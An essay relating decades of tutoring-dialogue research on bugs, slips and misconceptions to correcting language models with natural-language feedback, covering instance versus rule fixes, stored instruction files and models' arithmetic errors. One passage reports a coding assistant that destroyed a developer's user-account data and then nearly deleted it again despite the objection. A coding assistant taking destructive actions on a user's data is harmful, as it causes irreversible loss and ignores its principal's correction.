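# Lessons from tutoring-dialogue research for correcting AI models through natural language feedback

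## Correcting students and correcting models: the shared question

Researchers have studied tutoring dialogue, the talk between tutors and students, since the 1970s. They examine how a tutor finds the faulty idea behind a wrong answer, what the tutor then says about it, and whether the student does better afterwards. People now also correct language models with comments in ordinary words (natural-language feedback, as opposed to a score or a ranking), and they face a difficulty that tutors know well, which is that a learner can fix one answer and keep the habit that caused the mistake.

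Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant, a language model that edits files and runs commands, to find a fault in a program. While searching, the assistant writes a few temporary files and leaves them in the project folder. The developer complains, and the assistant deletes them, but in the next task it leaves new ones. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) paraphrase one developer's correction of a repeated mistake like this, taken from real sessions: "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping."

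If the assistant responded to the complaint only by removing those files, the developer got an instance fix, which corrects only the case at hand. A rule fix would correct every case that the faulty rule affected, including new ones, and leave other cases alone. After a rule fix, the assistant would delete its temporary files at the end of any task but still keep the log file that the developer had asked for.

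Developers spend a good deal of their time on such corrections. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) that users pushed back against the assistant's output in 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories for breakdowns revealed by a developer's objection. The chance of a breakdown in the next session on the same repository was 0.519 after a session with at least one breakdown and 0.336 after a session with none. All seven kinds of breakdown they distinguished tended to recur from one session to the next.

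That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a difficult project or an exacting developer would raise the rate in both sessions. The figures also do not track individual corrections, though some of the quoted episodes do. In one, a developer protested that the assistant had destroyed existing data by changing a "user pool", which stores an application's user accounts. Two turns later, an error message showed that the assistant's next change would also have deleted the pool. The assistant then wrote that it had just tried to modify the pool "AGAIN".

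### What tutoring researchers do

Tutoring researchers draw their evidence from three sources. Some record human tutors and go through the transcripts turn by turn, noting what the student got wrong, what the tutor asked or explained, and what the student did next.

Other researchers build tutoring programs. The best known, the Cognitive Tutors, follow a student's work step by step and, when the student asks for a hint, suggest a next step that fits the student's own path to the solution. They also keep a running estimate of which "knowledge components" the student has mastered. A knowledge component is roughly the knowledge that one step of a problem requires. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* takes its definition from Koedinger, Corbett and Perfetti (2012), who describe it as something one infers "from performance on a set of related tasks", so a single right answer is weak evidence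 of mastery.

Researchers also run experiments in which students take a pre-test, different groups get different teaching, and everyone takes a post-test. The more careful designs use several post-tests to measure how well students solve problems like the ones they practised, how well they solve different problems, how readily they learn new material, and how much they remember after a delay.

### Three routes by which a correction reaches a model

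Anything a tutor says has to go through the student's one memory, but a correction in words can reach a language model in three ways, which have very different lasting effects.

An in-context correction is one that the model reads in its current input. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4". This comment redirects one attempt but doesn't change the model for future tasks, because it leaves the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour) unchanged. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, compare the context window, the stretch of text a model can read at once, to human working memory. They add that models tend to attend less to the middle of the window than to its beginning and end, so a model can overlook a correction that falls in the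 middle of a long conversation.

A stored correction is text that someone saves outside the model and supplies again in later tasks. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding assistant, Claude Code, every session begins with a fresh context, so developers keep a file of standing instructions that the program loads at the start. The documentation advises adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a developer types the same correction as in the last session. Claude can also write notes from the corrections it receives. Both kinds of note enter the model's input as context but are not enforced, so a developer who needs to guarantee that an action is blocked has to set up a separate mechanism. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes stored text of this sort as "visible and editable", which is convenient because a person can read, narrow or delete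 the correction. However, Zhou and colleagues found that a model does not always act on such text even when it is available.

To train in a correction, developers use the comment to change the model's weights, so that the new behaviour should appear without a reminder. The comment's wording may be lost in the process. In another example from Tayal and colleagues, a reviewer judges that one response is better than another "because it addresses the edge case" (an unusual input that the program must handle). A common training method turns this into a preference pair, which records that the first response beat the second but leaves out the reason. Other methods train on the full critique and the revised answer. A trained-in correction is also harder to inspect or take back than a line in a file. Liang and colleagues note that retraining is costly and risks "catastrophic forgetting", the loss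 of older abilities.

None of the three works quite like a student's memory. According to Liang and colleagues, the brain gradually stores new information in a durable form, and each act of recall reopens the memory for a while, so that it can grow stronger, weaken or change. Hearing a correction therefore changes a student a little, and so does remembering it. Reading a note doesn't change a model's weights, however often the model reads it. But the note's wording stays the same each time, while a student may not remember a correction exactly after a few months.

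### Tests that separate an instance fix from a rule fix

Both kinds of fix produce the corrected answer, so whoever gives the correction needs to test further cases to tell them apart. The table lists five tests for two learners: a student who adds fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators, so that 1/2 + 1/3 comes to 2/5, and the assistant that leaves temporary files behind.

| Test | The student | The assistant |
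|---|---|---|
| The same item again | 1/2 + 1/3 once more | The same task, run again from the start |
| A close variant | 1/4 + 2/5 | Another repair in the same project |
| A new type of problem | A recipe that calls for half a cup and a third of a cup | A data analysis that creates scratch tables in a database |
| A case where the correction should not apply | 1/2 × 1/3, which needs no common denominator | A log file that the developer wants to keep |
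| A later or different setting | Fractions in a science lesson a month later | A new session on another project |

An instance fix passes the first test but may fail the others. Even the first test is harder for models than it sounds, because a model's output varies from run to run and a correct second attempt may be luck. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) measured this on 185 tasks that an AI agent had previously failed. The base agent simply tried again, while under the method being tested, Self-Direction, the agent also kept a written lesson from each repair. Of the tasks the base agent solved at the first new encounter, it solved only 52.4% again at the second, and 42.9% at both the second and the third. With lessons, the figures were 76.9% and 67.3%. That works out to 18 of the 185 tasks solved all three times without lessons and 35 with them. Lessons nearly doubled the number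 of dependable repairs, but about four in five tasks still had none, even though the agent was retrying the same tasks it had failed before.

Passing a test on close variants is stronger evidence of learning, though how much stronger depends on how close they are. *Rethinking Transfer* recounts how Edward Thorndike showed, early in the twentieth century, that people can do well on content they have practised but fail to use what they learned in a new situation. Psychologists call applying learning to a new situation "transfer", and they argued for a century about how often it happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, attributed the disagreement to studies that compared unlike things. They listed nine dimensions along which a test can differ from the original lesson, including the subject, the place, the time elapsed and the purpose of the task, and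 argued that a single estimate of "far" transfer makes no sense. The same caution applies to claims that a model has "generalised" a correction, because a new file in the same project is much closer to the corrected task than a new kind of task for another user.

Tests of scope, the set of situations to which a correction should apply, check for the opposite failure, over-application. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) worked with comments such as one telling a model to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and no explanation. They sorted test questions into three groups. "How can I implement backprop in Python?" is in scope, and "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" is out of scope. The third group, near-scope, is the informative one. It includes questions such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?", which shares vocabulary with the comment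 but calls for an ordinary prose answer. They found that putting the comment in the prompt led the models of the time to apply it where it did not belong. A test set with only in-scope questions would not reveal this error.

A few words in a correction often determine its scope. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" and "in this project, do not add new dependencies" both forbid bringing in outside code, but the first applies during one refactor and the second throughout the project. Zhou and colleagues treat only the second as a lasting rule.

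The test in a later setting checks for different problems in students and models. Students forget as weeks pass, whereas time alone doesn't change a model's weights or a saved note. A model may instead fail to apply a correction because its context has changed. It may be in a new session without the earlier conversation, or its instruction file may have grown. Anthropic recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, and warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions.

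### An attempt to join the two fields

*Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, EMNLP 2024) introduces FELT, a framework that is the main attempt to apply research on teaching to the correction of models. The paper argues that people who design natural-language feedback for models rely on "intuitive guesses" about what makes it useful. One project tries critiques and another tries hints, each with its own definition of feedback, so nobody can compare the results. Education researchers have classified and tested kinds of feedback for decades, and in one meta-analysis feedback made performance worse in 38% of cases.

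The framework is named after its four components: feedback, errors, learner and task. Tasks vary in their difficulty, instructions and type of answer, which can be closed or open-ended. The learner is the model, which has prior knowledge (shaped by its size, training data and training method) and a mechanism for processing feedback, such as in-context learning or reinforcement learning. Borges and colleagues observe that errors from guessing and systematic mistakes in reasoning reflect different degrees of understanding and deserve different treatment. Feedback varies in source, timing and content.

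Borges and colleagues give the most detail on the content of feedback, which they divide into four areas. If a coding assistant leaves temporary files behind, feedback on learner status would be "you left three debug files in the folder". Goal feedback would show what the finished folder should look like. Procedural feedback would be "delete temporary files before you stop", and peripheral feedback might explain what counts as a temporary file. When Borges and colleagues sorted earlier work on models into these areas, they found that 13 projects had used feedback on learner status and only three had shown the model the goal. Ten further dimensions describe the form of a message, including its level of detail, its style and whether it is positive or negative.

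FELT has two gaps that matter for choosing between an instance fix and a rule fix. None of its four content areas is dedicated to why the learner went wrong, and none of its ten dimensions records how widely a correction should apply. FELT also omits much of what education researchers consider central, such as motivation, emotion and the learner's sense of control, on the grounds that these do not currently apply to language models. That is reasonable, but it means that findings about students that depend on these factors may not carry over to models.

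The larger limit, which Borges and colleagues acknowledge, is that *Let Me Teach You* is an opinion piece. It offers a taxonomy and a research agenda, but no experiment showing that feedback that helps students also helps models. Borges and colleagues suggest that any parts of the framework that later fail in testing may show where models differ from human learners.

### The argument, premise by premise

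Many tutors would advise someone correcting a model to correct the cause of an error rather than its symptom. This advice rests on six premises, each of which could be true of students and false of models, or the other way round.

1. Errors have an underlying cause. Behind the wrong answer lies a stable faulty idea or procedure, which would also produce errors elsewhere. If the answer was a chance lapse, there is no rule to fix.
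2. Dialogue can reveal the cause. Different faulty ideas can lead to the same wrong answer, and a tutor's questions have to tell them apart. Where a tutor relies on the learner's own explanation, that explanation has to match what actually produced the error.
3. Naming the cause improves the correction. Telling the student "you added the bottoms as if they were separate whole numbers" has to work better than explaining once more how to add fractions.
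4. The learner takes the correction up. A student may ignore it, misunderstand it or reject it. A model may repeat it back and carry on as before.
5. The correction spreads to the right cases, and stops there.
6. It lasts, through the weeks for a student and through new sessions and crowded contexts for a model.

The third premise distinguishes this advice from a general faith in good teaching. A clear second explanation, with practice, might replace a faulty procedure that nobody had identified, and the student would then pass all five tests. So an experiment in which corrections spread and last supports correcting the cause only if it also included a comparison group whose correction left out the cause.

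## What lies under a wrong answer: slips, bugs and misconceptions

The best evidence for the first premise, that a stable fault lies behind a wrong answer, comes from children's written subtraction. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted to explain why a student makes a mistake. They described subtraction as a network of small procedures, such as comparing two digits or borrowing from the next column. A program could then replace a single procedure with a faulty version and work through a test as a student with that fault would. They called the faulty version a "bug", as programmers do, and named their system BUGGY.

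In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) treat the claim that a student has a bug as a prediction of which problems the student will get wrong and which digits the student will write. They accept a bug only if it generates the student's answers to a whole test, so chance errors can rarely pass for one. Slips don't meet that standard. In *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, VanLehn (1987) gives 7 − 3 = 5 as an example of a slip and notes that experts make such careless errors too.

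Burton later automated the diagnosis with a program called DEBUGGY, which found 76 bugs among thousands of students learning subtraction. In similar studies, other researchers found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers. By 1980, Brown and VanLehn were finding few new subtraction bugs and could account for "a substantial number of student errors", though far from all of them.

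### One wrong answer, several procedures

Suppose a student writes 52 − 37 = 25. The right answer is 15, and two well-known bugs give 25. A student with the Smaller-From-Larger bug subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. The units give 7 − 2 = 5 and the tens give 5 − 3 = 2. A student with the Borrow-No-Decrement bug borrows ten for the units, which gives 12 − 7 = 5, but never reduces the tens, which again give 5 − 3 = 2.

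| Procedure | 58 − 37 | 52 − 37 | 53 − 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| Smaller-From-Larger | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Borrow-No-Decrement | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| Smaller-From-Larger-With-Borrow | 21 | 15 | 14 |

The problem 53 − 37 distinguishes the two bugs, because the first gives 24 and the second gives 26. Most problems with borrowing would also distinguish them. If the top digit is *t* and the bottom digit is *b*, the first bug gives *b* − *t* and the second gives 10 + *t* − *b*. These are equal only when the digits differ by five, which happens in 5 of the 45 digit pairs that require borrowing. But a tutor who has seen only the one answer can't tell which bug produced it. It might also have been a slip, since a student who knows the whole method can lose track of a borrowed ten once.

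The last row of the table is more worrying because the student has a bug but still gets 52 − 37 right. The bug is Smaller-From-Larger-With-Borrow, which Brown and VanLehn also list. A student who has it reduces the tens but never adds ten to the units, and then takes the smaller units digit from the larger.

If the tutor says only "the answer is 15", a student who slipped can probably find the lapse. The student with Smaller-From-Larger compares 25 with 15 and sees that only the tens digit was wrong, although the error began in the units column. That student might sensibly guess that the fix is to take one off the tens whenever the top digit is too small. This would change the student's procedure from the second row of the table to the fourth, giving 15 on the corrected problem and 14 on the next one. The student with Borrow-No-Decrement at least looks at the right column, but still has to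 work out why the 5 should have become a 4.

### How a student comes to have a bug

A catalogue of bugs doesn't explain why students have these bugs and not others. Brown and VanLehn called their own catalogue an "extensional, ad hoc theory", meaning that it accounted for errors by combining items from a list. They developed repair theory to try to explain why particular bugs occur.

Brown and VanLehn wrote the correct method as twelve short rules, then deleted rules to represent what a student had never learned or had forgotten. The student follows the remaining rules until one of them is impossible to carry out, which Brown and VanLehn call an impasse. They observed that students, unlike most computer programs, rarely stop at an impasse and instead improvise a way past it, called a repair.

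A student who lacks the rule for borrowing when the top digit is too small gets stuck on 52 − 37 when trying to take 7 from 2. The student might swap the two digits, which produces Smaller-From-Larger, leave the column blank, or give up on the problem. The student might also write 0, reasoning that if you have two apples and somebody takes seven, you have none left. Students have shown all four of these bugs, and according to the theory, all four come from the same missing rule.

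Borrow-No-Decrement arises differently. If the student is missing the rule for reducing the next column, they can still carry out every remaining step, so there is no impasse and nothing to repair. Of two students who both write 25, one may therefore have got stuck and made something up, while the other had no reason to feel unsure.

A theory like this is only interesting if it also rules things out. Brown and VanLehn tried to block procedures so absurd that experts thought no student would follow them, such as one that borrows correctly from a zero but never from any other digit. They didn't entirely succeed. A filter that rejects answers with a blank in the middle removes one absurd procedure but also a bug that real students have. In a worked example with three deletions and four kinds of repair, the theory generated eleven procedures, eight of which they had observed. They presented this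 as work in progress and said the part dealing with missing rules had "known inadequacies".

VanLehn later traced some gaps back to the lessons. Six of 375 students with bugs always borrowed from the leftmost column, even when it wasn't adjacent to the column they were working on. Their textbooks had introduced borrowing with only two-column problems, where the leftmost column is always the adjacent one. Students who generalise from those examples cannot tell which description matters until they see a three-column problem.

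### Bugs that come and go

Bugs are often less stable than faults in a program, so one that a tutor diagnoses on Monday may be gone by Tuesday. VanLehn reports that bugs can appear and disappear over short periods, often with no teaching in between, and that one bug may replace another during a single test. He calls this bug migration.

One test paper he reproduces shows this happening. On three of the earlier problems, the student borrowed without reducing the next column, except where the borrowing came in the last possible place. The student then borrowed correctly on two problems, but borrowed from the leftmost column on seven later ones. The student also made a few slips. Anyone who saw only the two correct problems would have concluded that the student could subtract.

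VanLehn's explanation is that the student's procedure was stable but incomplete. It didn't specify where to borrow from, so the student kept reaching the same impasse and got past it with different repairs, one of which happened to be correct. Repair theory had predicted particular patterns of switching between repairs, and VanLehn found them in a study published in 1982. The fact that the prediction came first counts in the theory's favour, because an explanation devised afterwards could have been made to fit any pattern.

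So the first premise still holds, but the stable cause is now the gap, and the bug is only one way for the student to work around it. This makes prediction weaker, because a tutor who knows of a stable bug can predict the exact digits of the next wrong answer, while a tutor who knows only of a gap can predict a short list of likely answers that includes the right one. It also means the tutor should correct the gap rather than the bug, since a student who learns not to borrow from the leftmost column may switch to another repair.

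### Rare rules and useful ones

Another difficulty is that many faulty rules are rare. Payne and Squibb catalogued such "mal-rules" in school algebra, such as multiplying out 3(2x + 5) as 6x + 5. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used that catalogue to train models to make students' mistakes. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, their paper, reports that Payne and Squibb found a few mal-rules to be common and the rest rare, even within one school.

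When a mal-rule is rare, a single wrong answer that fits it is more likely to be a slip. Suppose one student in a hundred has a mal-rule that always produces a particular wrong answer to a problem, and each of the other 99 has a one-in-fifty chance of slipping into the same answer. About three students will write that answer, and only one of them will have the mal-rule. If slips are independent and equally likely on a second problem, a student who gives the mal-rule's predicted answer both times has about a 96% chance of having it. A tutor who suspects a mal-rule therefore needs to set more problems for which it predicts a specific answer.

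A different objection is that a faulty rule may not reflect a belief. Brown and VanLehn wrote in 1980 that bugs seem to reflect "mistaken beliefs about the skill". By 1987, VanLehn was describing arithmetic procedures as virtually meaningless to most students, who push symbols around without thinking about quantities. *A Framework for Cognitive Diagnosis* separates the two cases by treating errors from misconceptions as violations of a subject's principles. A student who believes that the order of the numbers makes no difference in subtraction violates a principle and will take 3 from 8 when asked for 3 − 8. Another student may write the same answer without any belief about order.

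Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1993), in *Misconceptions Reconceived*, doubt that misconceptions are faults that a teacher should remove. They hold that most are useful knowledge applied too widely. Smaller-From-Larger fits this view rather well, because until borrowing comes up, every column in the exercises has the larger digit on top and the rule always works. In diSessa's broader view, which he calls "knowledge in pieces", a learner has many small ideas that are each sound in some contexts, and errors come from using one in the wrong context.

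A subtraction test can't show whether the student's rule is simply wrong or right within limits, since both descriptions predict the same digits. But the tutor should replace a rule that is simply wrong, and teach the limits of one that is right within limits. Rejecting the second kind outright might lead the student to make mistakes in columns they used to get right.

### Arithmetic errors in language models

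Language models make at least one error that would fit in Brown and Burton's catalogue. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight pretrained models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Nearly all could work out *a* − *b* when *a* was larger, but most scored below 10% when *a* was smaller, typically because they gave the right number without its minus sign, as in 3 − 8 = 5.

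That is Smaller-From-Larger again, and some models make the error as regularly as any child. OLMo-2-13B got 3.7% of these problems right, but 95.6% if we ignore the sign, so the rule "leave out the minus sign" predicts about 92% of its answers exactly. The rule fits other models less well. Even ignoring the sign, Gemma-2-9B was right only a quarter of the time until the prompt included five solved examples. It then got the number right 96% of the time but never included the minus sign.

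Jobanputra and colleagues tested whether these models lacked any grasp of negative results by training a simple classifier on the internal activity of three of them. The classifier could tell whether the answer should be negative at least 99% of the time. The information was therefore present but didn't reach the output, though its presence doesn't prove that the models used it for anything. The instruction-trained versions of the eight models scored between 88% and 100% on the same problems.

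Other arithmetic errors seem to have no faulty rule behind them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, now several generations old, answer prompts like "226 − 68 =" in a single step. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, measured how the answer changed, and found about 200 important units in each of the later layers. Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely as the answer. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. No unit does the subtraction. The model gets the right answer because many of these units make it more likely at once, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

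Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The model had, if anything, more relevant heuristics for the problems it got wrong, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak. The difference was slight and the sample small. If the finding holds, a tutor would have no single faulty rule to name, because each heuristic is roughly sound, as in diSessa's picture, and the error lies in how they add up. They caution that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. The finding also gives little evidence about models that write out their working.

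Later work on larger models found clearer patterns in their errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Two kinds of error accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

In the first kind, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few places. This looks systematic, and it seems to come partly from how models read numbers. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three and is noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to group digits the same way, tends to misplace a number by three positions, while the Gemini models, which appear to read single digits, tend to misplace it by one. These errors have a stable cause, but it is a feature of the model's design that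 has no equivalent in students.

The second kind is a carrying error, in which the model carries a one when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Bie and colleagues compared these errors with tosses of a biased coin. If the model errs at each such column with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting a sum with *n* such columns right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2% and *n* at 15, the chance is 74%. They tested models on sums with exactly 15 of these columns and counted how many each model got right before its first error. The counts were often close to what a biased coin would give, though several models did better than predicted on the last column.

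These errors fall between a slip and a bug. We can predict where they will happen, as with a bug, but not whether they will happen on a given occasion. Telling the model to carry when a column reaches 10 would not help, because it already does so in most columns. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this view. It attributes errors in tasks with many similar symbols to imprecision in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of its input. Its formula for the error rate fitted several tasks, including some where the prompt spelled out the procedure.

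These findings don't give a single account of how models get arithmetic wrong, and a diagnosis that holds for one operation may not hold for another. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small pretrained models on 16,991 multiplications and found that the errors didn't follow the pattern known from addition. In small Qwen models, wrong digits towards the right-hand end of the answer usually had the same parity as the correct digits, while those further left tended to be off by one.

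### Asking the same question afresh

A student who is asked for 52 − 37 twice remembers the first attempt, so a tutor can't treat the two answers as independent. The tutor has to use new problems, and the student may change repairs between one problem and the next. But one can ask a model the same question in fifty new sessions and count how often it fails, and so measure the difference between a slip and a stable fault.

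*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 recent models. It used 136 families of four short tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The tasks in a family differ only in details like names or layout. Each model attempted every task six times.

For their main score, which is strict, they calculate the chance that four attempts drawn from a task's six are all correct, then multiply the results for the four tasks in a family. One failure in six attempts cuts a task's score to a third. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and had a strict score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on the strict score.

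On average, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed all six times, and the other half from tasks that it sometimes got right. So stable and occasional failures are both common, and we can't tell from a single wrong answer which kind it is.

More surprisingly, a model's stable failures were mostly limited to some of the variants in a family. A faulty rule should affect the whole family, just as Smaller-From-Larger gives wrong answers to both 52 − 37 and 53 − 37. Among the top 12 models, failing one task only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed at all, it failed one task and got the other three right every time. Yet different models often failed the same task. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, against 11 failures on the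 other three variants combined.

This has no obvious counterpart in students' errors. The fault is stable, but it belongs to one particular item. Correcting it would look like a complete success on that item, but there would be almost no other items for the correction to improve.

This may not hold for all errors. Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that some model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in seeing, such as miscounting overlapping objects. Faults in reasoning or in habits of work may spread more widely. Some of the other errors resemble ones familiar to tutors. In 8% of wrong attempts, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This is useful knowledge applied too widely. Of 132 failures in carrying out simple text procedures, nearly all by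 small models, 42 were clear slips, with the right result in the working and a different one in the final answer. A language model assigned these labels, and people only spot-checked them.

Showing that a model has a bug also requires looking at the wrong answers themselves, as Brown and Burton's method does. The strict score isn't enough because it records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model answers 53 − 37 twenty times and is wrong nine times. If all nine wrong answers are 24, the model is probably using Smaller-From-Larger on some attempts and the correct method on others, rather like VanLehn's student. If the nine answers are all different, there is no rule to correct.

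Such a test can fail if developers turn off the randomness in a model's output, because even a slip may then come out the same every time. Jobanputra and colleagues ran the pretrained models that way, so their evidence for a stable fault comes from the range of problems rather than from repetition. A test with few attempts can also miss errors, since a model that fails one time in ten has a 53% chance of getting through six attempts without one.

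The developer whose coding assistant leaves temporary files behind could use the same method before writing a correction. If the assistant leaves files in two runs out of twenty, it already cleans up most of the time, and a rule telling it to do so may add little. If it leaves them in all twenty, trying different tasks may show that it cleans up everywhere except in this one project, where a test script creates the files after the assistant has finished.

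## Finding the cause of an error through dialogue

Brown and Burton worked from written tests, but a tutor can also ask a student what they were thinking. According to the second premise, such questions can reveal which faulty idea caused a wrong answer, though transcripts show that tutors rarely ask them.

Graesser, Person and Magliano (1995), in *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring*, compared ordinary tutoring with an ideal that many theories of teaching share, in which the tutor identifies a student's error, corrects it, diagnoses the misconception behind it, and then corrects the misconception. They transcribed 44 hour-long sessions in which three graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods, and 22 in which ten high-school students tutored seventh-graders in algebra. These tutors, like most in schools, were not experts at tutoring.

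Only 3% of the tutors' contributions dealt with bugs or misconceptions, and only 5% of their questions arose from a student's error. The tutors openly acknowledged an error 24% of the time. More often they inserted the right answer (38%), gave a hint (28%) or began a long explanation (25%). They responded to wrong answers with positive feedback (31%) more often than with negative feedback (24%). In one exchange, a tutor pointed to a bar graph and asked what it was called. The student called it a histogram, and the tutor agreed and added "or a bar graph", a correction the student may never have noticed.

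Graesser and colleagues attribute the lack of diagnosis partly to politeness, since open criticism can embarrass or discourage a student, and partly to the difficulty of working out what a student's misconception is. Yet earlier studies found that tutoring outperformed classroom teaching by 0.4 to 2.3 standard deviations, mostly with tutors no more skilled than those Graesser and colleagues studied. Students seem to do well with hardly any diagnosis, so the success of tutoring is not evidence that diagnosis helps.

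Putnam (1987) studied six experienced teachers as each taught addition to five simulated students and one real one. The teachers worked through a "curriculum script", a loosely ordered set of skills and activities, and did not build up the detailed picture of each student's misconceptions that Putnam had initially assumed they would. VanLehn writes in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that tutors typically move to the next type of problem once the student has got two or three right.

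McArthur, Stasz and Zmuidzinas (1991), in *Tutoring Techniques in Algebra*, videotaped expert teachers and concluded that they were intelligent planners in several respects. Yet VanLehn's review cites the group's 1990 study, along with Putnam's, as evidence that tutors rarely ask questions that could reveal a specific misconception. The main exception in the review is Collins and Stevens's work from the 1970s on tutors who questioned students about the causes of heavy rainfall. These tutors uncovered misunderstandings and discussed each one until the student gave it up. VanLehn points out that the other studies show only that tutors seldom do this, not that they can't.

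### What tutors can tell about a student

In *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997) tested whether tutors can tell what their students believe. Eleven undergraduates studying biology or nursing tutored eighth-graders on blood circulation. Twice in each session, the student drew the path of the blood and talked about it, while the tutor drew and described what they thought the student believed. Equipment failures left 15 tutor-student pairs to analyse.

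The tutors were fairly good at judging what a student lacked. Students left out 46% of the 38 correct pieces of knowledge on the researchers' list, and tutors correctly identified 63% of these gaps. But they detected only 7% of the false ideas that students expressed. Tutors recognised a student's overall picture of circulation 82% of the time when it was the most accurate one, but only 15% of the time when it was any other. The tutors mostly seem to have assumed that students knew whatever the students had been told.

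Each tutor taught one student freely, then a second using only general prompts for the student to explain more. Tutors detected 13% of false ideas in the prompted sessions and none in the free ones. Perhaps tutors find out more by listening than by explaining. However, the prompted session always came second, after the tutor had some practice, and only five of the 15 pairs came from the free sessions.

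Chi, Siler and Jeong reached a similar conclusion in a longer 2004 article and suggested a reason: tutors judge students against their own correct knowledge. A tutor can find gaps by checking whether the student knows what the tutor knows, but this won't reveal the student's false ideas, because the tutor doesn't share them.

A developer who corrects a coding assistant is in much the same position. The developer can easily see that the assistant didn't delete its temporary files, but may never guess the reason if it is an assumption that nobody on the project shares, such as that the files are there for people to inspect.

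### How programs diagnose errors

Tutoring programs can be better at diagnosing false ideas, because their designers can write down wrong rules as well as right ones. The difficulty of the diagnosis depends largely on what information the program receives. In *Student Modelling*, VanLehn (1987) distinguishes programs that receive only the final answer, those that receive the steps leading to it, and those that ask enough questions to approximate the student's thinking.

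DEBUGGY used only students' final answers, which it compared with a list of known bugs called a bug library. VanLehn calls assembling the library the biggest hurdle in this approach. For subtraction, researchers had to analyse several thousand tests by hand. If a student has a bug that isn't in the library, the program looks for a combination of other bugs that fits the answers, and may get the diagnosis completely wrong.

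Combinations of bugs are hard to diagnose even with a complete bug library. Suppose a student writes 0 whenever the top digit is 0, and otherwise takes the smaller digit from the larger. The student answers 30 for 50 − 28, which the first bug alone would produce, and 744 for 712 − 56, which the second bug, Smaller-From-Larger, alone would produce. Some students had four bugs at once. The original BUGGY had 55 bugs, which would make about nine million combinations of four, so DEBUGGY didn't try them all. It started with the few bugs that explained some of the student's answers and paired them up, adding pairs that involved bugs known to be hidden by others. It then built larger combinations from the pairs that best fit the student's answers.

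In model tracing, a program follows the student's steps using rules for solving the problem correctly and "buggy rules" for common mistakes. At each step, it works out every move that the rules allow and looks for the one the student made. *A Comparison of Model-Tracing and Constraint-Based Intelligent Tutoring Paradigms* (Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal) describes such a tutor for statistical tests. One of its buggy rules chooses the *z* statistic for a small sample when the correct choice is *t*. If a student does this, the tutor gives the explanation attached to that rule.

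VanLehn notes that a student who guesses a step correctly will get credit for knowing the rule. If the student makes a mistake that no buggy rule covers, the program can report only that something is wrong. The designers also need a realistic model of every strategy they want the program to recognise, including its typical mistakes, which takes a lot of work. Ainsworth, Grimshaw and Underwood (1999) cite an estimate that intelligent tutoring systems in general need at least 200 hours of development for each hour of instruction.

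Constraint-based tutors require less work because they ignore how the student reached a solution and check only whether it breaks a constraint, a rule that all correct solutions obey. Each constraint states when it applies and what the solution must then satisfy. In an example that Kodaganallur and colleagues take from Ohlsson and Rees, if a student adds *x*/*d*₁ and *y*/*d*₂ and answers (*x* + *y*)/*d*, then *d*, *d*₁ and *d*₂ must all be equal.

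A student who says that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 violates this constraint, and so does a student who finds a common denominator but forgets to adjust the numerators and answers 2/6. The constraint doesn't distinguish between these errors, although the first student has missed the whole idea of a common denominator and the second has missed one step.

Kodaganallur and colleagues built a tutor of each kind for the same statistics problems. The constraint-based tutor took less effort to build, but at first it couldn't explain common mistakes as precisely, such as dividing by *n* rather than *n* − 1 when calculating a sample's standard deviation. To give a specific explanation, they had to add a constraint for that mistake, and each such constraint is in effect an entry in a bug library.

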